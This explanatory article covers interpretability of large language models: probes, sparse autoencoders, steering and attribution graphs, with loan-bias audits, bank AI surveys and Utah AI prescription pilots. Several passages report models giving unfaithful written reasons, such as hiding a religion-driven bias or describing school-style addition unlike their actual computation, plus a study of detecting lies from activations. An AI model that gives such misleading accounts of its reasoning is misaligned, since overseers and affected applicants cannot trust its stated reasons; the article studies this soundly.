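# Interpretability of large language models in everyday products and high-stakes decisions

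## What it means to explain a language model's output

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then trained further to follow instructions. Interpretability is the study of how such a model's inputs and internal computation produce its outputs. An explanation is narrower in scope, an account for a particular person of why a model produced a particular output.

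People wanted explanations from AI systems before LLMs existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cites MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system with an explanation facility. MYCIN ran on rules, so it could display the rule it had just applied. LLMs don't have such rules, and although their developers design the training procedure, they have to find out afterwards what the model learned.

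### From a loan question to a score

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to approve or deny loan applications. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters and study its internals. A prompt of this kind gives the applicant's name, credit score, income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value), and asks the model to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

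Before the model computes anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. "Loan" is usually one token, while an unusual surname may be split into three or four. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand, and then passes the lists through its 48 layers. The list that a layer computes for a token is called the token's activation.

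Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the last token in the question can take up something from the name and something from the credit score. A block with the name MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to what was already there:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

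As a simplified example, suppose activations have only three numbers and the last token reaches the final layer with the activation (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). Attention adds (0.5, 0, 0.1) and the MLP adds (−0.1, 0.4, 0), which gives (0.6, 0.5, −0.2). The model has a list of weights for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding weight and adds the products. With weights (2, 1, 0) for "A" (approval) and (1, 0, −1) for "B" (denial), "A" scores 1.7 and "B" scores 0.8.

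The margin is 0.9 in favour of approval, which gives approval a probability of about 71 per cent if "A" and "B" are the only possible answers. Tripathy and Buckmann restricted the model to those two answers by setting the score of every other token to minus infinity, and treated the margin as a measure of the model's confidence. In ordinary use, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so it runs hundreds of times to write a refusal letter.

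Anyone who downloads the model can check every multiplication in this chain, but that won't help them understand the loan decision. A conventional credit scorecard is readable because each weight applies to a named factor, adding points for income, for example, or subtracting them for a missed payment. The weights (2, 1, 0) apply to positions in a list, and nobody assigned those positions a meaning. The positions don't tend to acquire one meaning each in training, either. Barez and colleagues describe how single units in a network often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection.

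The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, so concepts have to share numbers. In the toy example, the second number, 0.5, might be 0.6 for a good credit score minus 0.1 for heavy debts, but the 0.5 alone doesn't show this. Superposition remains a hypothesis for real LLMs, and units with mixed meanings can arise in other ways. Either way, the parameters don't correspond one-to-one with the concepts a loan officer would use.

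### One answer, or the model in general

An explanation can cover a single output, such as "Denied because the debts are too high for the income", or a model's behaviour over thousands of outputs, such as "This model marks down applications from certain neighbourhoods". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call an explanation of a single output a local explanation. They formally define it as a simple function that behaves like the model for inputs close to the one being explained, but not necessarily for others. For example, ten more points of credit score might add 0.1 to the margin for applicants similar to the one who was denied. That could be a good local explanation and still be quite wrong for someone with twice the income.

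Whether a person needs an explanation of one output or of the whole system depends on what they have to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) matches clinicians with explanations in terms of clinical features, ordinary users with a rationale in everyday language, and policymakers and auditors with summaries of the whole system. Such a summary is little help to an applicant who has been refused, because it gives the odds for a group rather than the reason for one refusal. But a regulator could read a thousand individual explanations, find each of them reasonable, and miss a pattern that appears only when they are taken together.

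### The reasons a model writes

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This may not be an accurate record of the model's internal computation, though it is easy to read it as one.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes properties of explanations that are easy to confuse when the text is fluent. An explanation is plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at the result. Truthfulness is a separate property, which means agreement with the facts outside the model. For example, the explanation "The applicant's debts take up 45 per cent of income" may be true and may be just what a banker would say, even if the debts had no effect on the model's score.

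*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) divides unfaithful explanations into two kinds, incomplete and unsound. A reply that cites only the applicant's debts is incomplete if the applicant's name also affected the score, and unsound if the debts had no effect. Incompleteness is harder for a reader to notice, because the factors the reply cites did affect the score.

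A model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its decision, because it generates them token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces them to match. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that asking for reasons may itself change the decision, and that models can give coherent but misleading rationales because of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination or bias. It considers genuine introspection unlikely.

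Other evidence shows that a model's written reasons do carry information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave one model's explanations to other models, which then tried to predict the first model's behaviour. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model studied, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation that names the main factor and leaves out a smaller one will usually still allow good predictions, and the omission matters a great deal if the smaller factor is the applicant's religion.

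### Changing the input

A paired test checks whether a detail affects a model's answer, without relying on the model's own explanation. The tester runs the model on two inputs that differ only in that detail, such as an applicant's name, and compares the answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, any difference must come from the detail.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused. Both versions had the same income, debts, loan and property ratio. Only the neighbourhood data changed, from an area with a high share of minority residents to a mostly White area of similar income in the same metropolitan region. Four small open-weight models then judged every application, always returning their highest-scoring token to avoid random variation.

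Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the New York applications when the data described a majority-Hispanic area, and 34.0 per cent of the same applications when it described a White one. Neighbourhood income could also differ by up to 10 per cent within a pair, but a difference that small is unlikely to explain the gap.

An audit can also miss differences if it compares only a model's decisions and not the reasons it gives. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the one from the minority area. This difference was statistically significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

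Paired tests can also check written reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated these tests for seven models in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One LLM reads sample applications, proposes details that might sway a decision, and writes versions that strengthen or remove each detail. The model under test then judges both versions. If the detail has no influence, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other, and a standard statistical test (McNemar's) checks whether any imbalance is more than chance. Another LLM then checks whether the reasons given in the flipped cases cite the detail. If no more than 30 per cent do, the detail counts as an unspoken influence.

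Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they included a sentence pointing to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Each chain of thought reads well alone, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

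This method also has limits. A rewritten application may change more than the tester intended; a quality check in the same study removed 42 per cent of the candidate details, many of which would have made the result harder to interpret. A paired test can also detect only the influence of details that a person or model has selected to vary. The same limit applies to related methods such as Shapley values, which divide a score among the input factors, and counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision.

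### Reading and changing the internals

A paired test can show that a name affects a model's answer, but not how. To learn how, researchers have to study the model's activations.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for race, a researcher runs many applications through the model, labels each activation with the group that the applicant's name suggests, and fits weights that separate the groups. Suppose the fitted weights in the toy example are (0, 1, −1), and any result above 0.5 indicates a Black-associated name. The activation (0.6, 0.5, −0.2) gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the probe classifies the name as Black-associated. Barez and colleagues advise keeping probes simple, because a powerful probe can compute the property itself from small pieces of information, in which case its success reveals little about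 the model.

A probe finds only what its builder went looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many thousands, a feature being a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable concept. The SAE's encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Training minimises

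rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where the number λ sets the price of using features at all. Because every active feature costs something, most strengths end up at zero, and this is the sparsity in the name.

Suppose the toy SAE has eight features. For the activation (0.6, 0.5, −0.2), the encoder assigns strengths of 0.6 to feature 2, 0.2 to feature 6, and 0 to the other six. The decoder's direction is (1, 1, 0) for feature 2 and (0, −0.5, −1) for feature 6, so its output is 0.6 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −0.5, −1), which equals the original activation. Researchers, often with the help of another LLM, then look up which texts activate each feature most. If feature 2 responds to good credit scores and feature 6 to heavy debts, the activation's second value, 0.5, is the sum of 0.6 from good credit scores and −0.1 from heavy debts.

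In practice, SAE features can duplicate or absorb one another, a second training run may produce a different set, and a feature with a convincing label may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Researchers test whether it does by ablation, which means removing a feature or component and seeing whether the output changes. With these weights for "A" and "B", the toy margin happens to equal the sum of the three numbers in the activation. Without feature 2, the activation is (0, −0.1, −0.2) and the margin drops from 0.9 to −0.3, so the model denies the loan. Without feature 6, the margin rises to 1.2 and the model still approves the loan. For this applicant, the approval depended on the credit score, and the debts counted slightly against approval.

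Steering pushes where ablation removes. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activation:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The direction can come from a probe's weights or an SAE feature. Tripathy and Buckmann ran pairs of applications through the model that differed only in whether the name was Black- or White-associated, then averaged the differences in activations across the pairs. Researchers usually change the activations at a middle layer and let the remaining layers run as normal.

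Steering can also test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, which the probe alone cannot show. Adding the race probe's direction, (0, 1, −1), to the toy activation with strength 1 gives (0.6, 1.5, −1.2). This raises the probe's reading from 0.7 to 2.7 but leaves the margin at 0.9, so race has no effect on the loan in this model even though the probe can read it clearly.

A second model could have the same activation but different output weights, so that its margin is the first number plus twice the third. Its margin starts at 0.2, an approval, and the same push lowers it to −1.8, a denial. The probe gives identical readings for both models. Those readings show a correlation, and establishing a cause requires changing the activation.

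The distinction also holds outside toy examples. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that sorted SAE features by how much a probe relied on them and how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. Ablating features that scored high on both measures flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

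The race and gender directions in a model's activations sometimes affect its output. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes hiring tests in which realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, led to differences of up to 12 per cent in interview rates between racial or gender groups. Neutralising the race and gender directions cut the differences to under 1 per cent in most cases and below 2.5 per cent in all cases. If the models had stored those attributes without using them, the edit should have had very little effect.

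Interventions can also mislead. If removing a direction leaves the answer unchanged, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If pushing activations along a direction changes the answer, Barez and colleagues warn that the push may have disturbed several features at once or worked through a pathway the model does not normally use. A successful push shows only that the direction can influence a decision. Removing the direction from a given applicant's own activations comes closer to testing whether it did influence that applicant's decision.

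### Who can use which method

A bank's customer or an assistant's user sees the text of the answer and any reasons given with it. The assistant's user can ask the same question again under another name, but assistants usually pick each token with some randomness, so the two replies may differ by chance. It takes hundreds of such pairs to tell whether the name affects the reply.

Outside auditors can run those hundreds of queries if the developer allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks access by what an auditor sees. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds partial views such as the chain of thought, token probabilities or some activations, and white-box access adds all activations, the parameters and the architecture. In practice, outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. The labels are not quite standard, since *Expanding External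 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the chain of thought in black-box access in some cases. It also stresses that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs.

Probes, SAEs, ablation and steering all require access to a model's activations, so only developers and people who work with open-weight models can use them. Orgad and colleagues point out that worry about the most powerful models motivates much of the research, yet those models are often closed to researchers. Results from an open-weight model also don't automatically apply to products built on it. A bank that has trained the model further on its own records, or that puts its own instructions before every question, is running a slightly different system from the one researchers studied.

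More data or compute can help an auditor more than greater access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three resources and measured how well simulated audits did. One audit estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries or a larger auditing network reduced it by as much as 0.10. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the outputs alone. But the audited models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the figures do not carry over directly to an LLM that reads a mortgage file.

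The order was reversed for detecting lies in four LLMs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector with 100 sample conversations and the activations of a single layer scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.90 for one with 3,000 conversations and no activations. But the score of the detector with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from its training data. It had learned a correlation that held for the lies it was trained on but was less reliable for new kinds.

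## Where language models now advise and decide, and why that raises the stakes

How much an unexplained output matters depends on what happens to it next. A model drafts when a person edits its text before anyone relies on it. It advises when it recommends something and a person makes the choice. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone approving it first. A model can go from advising to deciding without any change to its parameters if people stop checking its output.

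An assistant in a phone or a smart speaker mostly advises. It explains a bill or suggests a route, and the user chooses whether to act on it. An assistant that places an order by itself, though, has made a small decision. General chatbots also mostly advise, but some specialised ones now have a formal role in medicine. Utah has authorised a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions using a system that *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes as an AI chatbot. The state has also allowed August AI, a health companion app, to authorise routine refills, but the app had not started doing so by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

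Banks use AI in all three roles. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that the Swiss bank UBS has given its employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents. Agents are programs that use a model, usually an LLM, to carry out tasks in several steps. Because an employee is in charge of each one, UBS's agents probably draft and advise more than they decide, but the figure measures only how many there are.

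JPMorgan Chase uses models it built itself for fraud prevention, software engineering and risk identification. Fraud teams have long relied on scoring models that are not LLMs. These take a fixed set of fields, such as the amount and time of a payment, and return a number. If the bank blocks every payment above a certain score, the scoring model makes the decision, and an LLM that then summarises the case for an analyst only drafts text.

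### What 300 bank executives reported

FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. Microsoft and the software company SAS sponsored the research. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that all but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, but that count includes older predictive models. Eighty-two per cent of the banks used generative AI, the category that includes LLMs, in decision-making, and 41 per cent used agents. A bank where a loan officer reads an LLM's summary of a file before ruling on it could be counted in the 82 per cent.

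Far fewer banks let AI decide alone. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of the executives said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale. A quarter expected this within two years, and 76 per cent within five. The 10 per cent figure does not measure how many banks let LLMs decide. Banks have approved simple loans with automatic scorecards for decades, and the executives may have differed over whether to include those.

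Only 18 per cent said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance for AI models, meaning roughly that rules for approving, monitoring and withdrawing a model are part of daily work. Some 42 per cent lacked a "kill switch", a defined way to shut down a model that crosses preset limits. And 92 per cent had at least one model running outside formal governance. For this last figure, Gibson specifies a large language model, while EconoTimes refers to AI models in general. The difference matters because a chatbot that one team adopted without permission poses a different problem from an unsupervised credit model.

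In the survey's best-known result, 63 per cent of respondents would consider a less transparent model if it performed better. That may be reasonable, since a creditworthy applicant might well prefer a more accurate model even if it is opaque. But the question also covered better returns and liquidity, which benefit the bank. A model could raise returns by turning away reliable borrowers whose loans are too small to earn much.

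The survey relies on what executives said about their own banks, and SAS, which sells risk and compliance software, gains if banks worry about governance. A separate survey is consistent with this one. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), only 18 per cent of banking executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. FT Longitude's figure was also 18 per cent, but the match is a coincidence because the questions were different. Grant Thornton also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on the subject.

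### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

Utah lets companies test AI products under a temporary exemption from particular state rules. In early October 2026 a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app returns a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Neither ASCO AI in Oncology nor ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the system as an LLM. It is relevant here because it moves from advising to deciding in stages, according to the company's own account as reported by ABC News.

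| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | Advises |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Decides |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Decides |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. The company says clinicians' agreement with its recommendations is above 96 per cent.

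A human remains legally responsible throughout. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription goes out under a supervising physician's licence, and the company must carry insurance that covers harm from the AI or self-insure. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for such harm in its terms of service and states that Utah does not endorse the product. But in the third stage, most prescriptions will carry the authority of a physician who never looks at the case. It is also unclear whether federal law allows this. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal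 review.

### From one error to 10,000 people

People often argue that wide use makes interpretability necessary because models make a great many decisions, firms using the same model share its errors, people review less of its work, it receives inputs that testing didn't cover, and its fluent answers don't show how uncertain they are. These are real problems, but better testing and a fair appeals process might solve some of them without anyone understanding the model.

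If one in every 1,000 decisions by a bank's model is a wrong refusal, the model will wrongly refuse 10,000 people over ten million decisions. Human loan officers with the same error rate would also wrongly refuse 10,000, and if they erred once in 500, switching to the model would halve the number. So volume alone is a reason to measure the error rate, which an auditor can do without access to the model's internals. Rechecking 10,000 decisions chosen at random should reveal about ten errors.

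Loan refusals are hard to check because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and looking inside the model wouldn't show whether they would have.

The overall error rate also doesn't show who the 10,000 wrongly refused applicants are. A single model tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the same circumstances come up, whereas a thousand loan officers would make different ones. If all the errors fell on 20,000 applicants with seasonal incomes, half of that group would be wrongly refused while the overall rate stayed at 0.1 per cent. The auditor's sample would contain about 20 seasonal workers, ten of them wrongly refused. Once someone noticed what the ten had in common, paired tests could confirm the pattern. Interpretability could help people notice it, for instance if the same SAE feature was unusually active in all ten cases.

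### An appeal to the same model

Suppose all 10,000 people appeal, and the bank sends the appeals to a second firm. The number who lose again is

10,000 × q

where q is the probability that the second firm repeats an error the first one made. If the second firm errs independently, at the same rate of one in 1,000, then q is 0.001 and ten people lose their appeal. If it runs the same model on the same file with the same instructions, q is close to 1 and nearly all of them lose. Different instructions, or further training on the second firm's own records, would put q somewhere in between. At 0.4, for example, 4,000 people would lose twice.

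Ten is too optimistic even for human reviewers, since a file that misled one person is more likely than most to mislead another. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independent errors either, because developers train on much of the same public text. The size of q in real banking is unknown. Adoption figures like FT Longitude's show how many banks use AI, but not how many rely on the same model.

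Testing and appeals can handle most of this. The second firm can estimate q by running its system on cases where the first firm has already found an error. The bank can also assign appeals to a person who reads the file before seeing the model's answer. Understanding the model is more useful for fixing the error. If the developer finds out why the model misreads seasonal incomes, one correction can reach every firm that shares the model and installs the update.

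### When reviewers step back

Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, objected in a letter to Utah that human review in pilots like the state's becomes episodic instead of continuous. Utah's medical board had already asked the state to suspend Doctronic's refill pilot. In reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal, and that the company had to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

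Early figures from the State of Utah were favourable. Clinicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, the system tended to be too cautious, and the disagreements generally carried mild risk. But agreement rates mostly reflect common cases, and lighter review is worrying because of rare ones.

If the system in the acne pilot seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have about a 55 per cent chance (0.999^600) of passing the first two stages, with roughly 600 patients, without a single such event. It would take about 3,000 patients without serious harm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

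For mild acne this may be acceptable, since a poorly chosen cream seldom does lasting damage. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is likewise less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has also improved a test without looking inside the model, by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before Doctronic's pilot can move to lighter review. The pilot originally needed only 250 in total, so a few common drugs might have supplied nearly all the evidence for the rest.

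Understanding how the system reaches its recommendations would help if it let physicians identify in advance the patients the system would treat wrongly. For example, a physician who knew that a recommendation depended on the lighting in a photograph could catch an error that otherwise looked like a reasonable choice. But no current method is reliable enough to replace the evidence from those 3,000 patients.

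### Inputs nobody tested

A conventional credit scorecard uses only the information it has fields for. An LLM responds to whatever the applicant writes, including a letter about spending a year working on a fishing boat for a share of the catch. If applications can differ in just 20 yes-or-no details, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 details there are about a trillion, and a bank that tested ten million of them would cover about one in 100,000.

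The case for understanding how a model works is strongest for applications nobody has tested. A tester who knows only the outputs has to assume that the model will handle these like the tested ones. If researchers knew which factors the model used and how it combined them, they could work out what it would do with a new combination. Current methods make this only partly possible, and they can also fail on new inputs, as the lie detector in Goyal and colleagues' study often did on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

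An easier safeguard is to limit what the system can do. Nolla's system may be given a face unlike any in its training data, but it can't respond with an untested drug. Doctronic's system must pass a case to a physician when the information conflicts or the case is more complex than agreed limits allow. Banks can watch for drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions change after training, although only 19 per cent of those in the FT Longitude survey did so in real time. Such limits suit narrow tasks. A general chatbot is useful because people can ask it anything, so its developer can't restrict it to a short list of approved answers.

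### Fluent answers and hidden doubt

The toy loan model in the previous section gave approval a probability of 71 per cent. A scoring model would report 0.71, and the bank could send every case between 0.25 and 0.75 to a loan officer. An LLM that writes to the customer may produce much the same confident sentence at 71 per cent as at 99 per cent.

Testing can recover some of the doubt that is missing from a model's text. The developer can record the model's probabilities and check their calibration, that is, whether answers with a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. But these probabilities apply to the next token. If a model has already written three paragraphs in favour of approval, "approve" will usually be a very likely next word, even if the case was close at the beginning. Probes are one way to look for signs of doubt in the model's internal activations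 that never reached the text.

Appeals do little to solve this problem. A borrower who is refused a loan at least knows there is a decision to contest, and in many places has a legal right to reasons. Someone who asks a phone assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together gets a calm, well-written reply, and has no decision to appeal and no obvious reason to ask anyone else.

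## A medical diagnosis and the model's written reasons

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, which one further symptom a doctor should ask a patient about. The patient was a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly high.

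The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can lead to seizures. Neither the prompt nor anything the model had written so far contained the word "pre-eclampsia". The model might have inferred the diagnosis internally and then chosen a question to confirm it, as a doctor would. Or it might have learned that in medical texts a question about eyesight tends to follow a mention of pregnancy and high blood pressure, with no diagnosis involved. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, because both processes produce the same answer. The researchers worked at Anthropic and could also examine the model's activations.

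### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active while a model processed one prompt, with arrows showing how each feature affected later features and the next token. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to make one.

A sparse autoencoder can list the features active at one layer, but it doesn't show how they produce other features ten layers later, because the MLP blocks in between mix the features together. The researchers trained a substitute for these blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It also uses sparse features (30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but it predicts each MLP block's output from its input. Each feature can also contribute to the predictions for all later blocks, which shortens the chains of features that researchers have to follow.

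Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues used only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence.

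To study a single prompt, they correct the copy in two ways. They measure each gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output and add it back as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that both reach the output in the same way.

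With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target feature

All the edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if the input passes a threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers for a pre-eclampsia feature with a threshold of 1:

| Source feature | Activation | Connection weight | Edge |
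|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| High blood pressure | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Headache | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The input to the pre-eclampsia feature is 5.0, so its strength is also 5.0. If its connection to a feature for visual symptoms has a weight of 0.6, it adds 3.0 to that feature's input. Without the pregnancy feature, the input to the pre-eclampsia feature would be 2.0, and it would still be active, though more weakly. If the blood pressure feature were also missing, the input would be 0.5 and the pre-eclampsia feature would be off.

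A real graph is far larger. About a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the features and edges that contribute most to the output. It typically removes nine features in ten, and the pruned graph still explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features and use their judgement to group those with related meanings by hand.

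### From symptoms to a question

In the pre-eclampsia graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms fed into features for possible diagnoses. Pregnancy had by far the strongest effect on the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. Features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

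After its answer, the model also wrote a rationale that named pre-eclampsia and called visual disturbances a red flag, which agrees with the graph. But the rationale doesn't rank the symptoms, and the ranking is useful to a doctor. Pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth, and a model that relies mainly on pregnancy might be less likely to suggest it for a woman who had her baby last week. A paired test could check this by giving the model the same blood pressure and liver results for a pregnant patient and for one who has just given birth. The idea for the test comes from the graph, but anyone with access to the model can run it.

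The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. This switched off the features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia and changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, a common sign of gallbladder disorders.

Suppression in these experiments is a stronger intervention than ablation, because the researchers force a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength. This might change the answer just by disrupting the model. That explanation is less likely here because the new answer fits the rival diagnosis already in the graph, and there is no particular reason to expect that answer from a disrupted model. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

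The researchers ran a more demanding test on a simpler prompt, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The medical equivalent would be to activate the features for meningitis in place of those for pre-eclampsia and see whether the model asks about a stiff neck.

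### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked the prompts themselves, and the cases they published are successes. They describe the medical cases as simple, with textbook symptoms and a clear leading diagnosis, and warn that the result is no reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

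Another of their medical prompts produced a less clear graph. A 45-year-old man has fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asks about chest pain. Its written rationale is long and well organised, and mentions both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. In the graph, features for both conditions support the question. But the coronary features receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell where the rest of their input came from. The model may have compared the two conditions, or it may have asked about chest pain because acute coronary syndrome can kill quickly. A doctor couldn't tell from the rationale that the model's reason for asking was unresolved.

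Some of the gaps come from the method itself. Because the graph reuses the original attention patterns, it can show that information about the pregnancy reached the last token but not why attention moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later. The graphs still don't show what happens inside the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues think it very possible that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. The patient's race, for example, could have had an effect even if the graph has no feature for it.

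Tracing is also slow. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes, but needs an hour or two to understand the overall mechanism and longer to validate that understanding. A clinic asking a model 100 questions a day would need 100 to 200 hours of expert time each day, and at the 2025 success rate, about 75 of the graphs would be unsatisfactory. The method is better suited to studying a type of question before a model is deployed than to explaining an answer to a patient during an appointment.

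Outsiders can use circuit tracing on some models. Anthropic has released software for tracing popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, lists the small models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B among those it supports. Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old, and its successors may handle the same patient quite differently.

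### Adding 36 and 59

The model's written rationale was consistent with the graph in the pre-eclampsia case, but reading the model's reasons instead of tracing its computation would have failed in an arithmetic example from the same paper.

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the answer along two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, with something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

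When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced this longer conversation and found the same features active as before, with one path estimating the approximate sum and another computing the last digit.

The model's account describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training on sums shaped the two paths it uses to add, while its explanation imitates the ones in its training text that people wrote about their own arithmetic.

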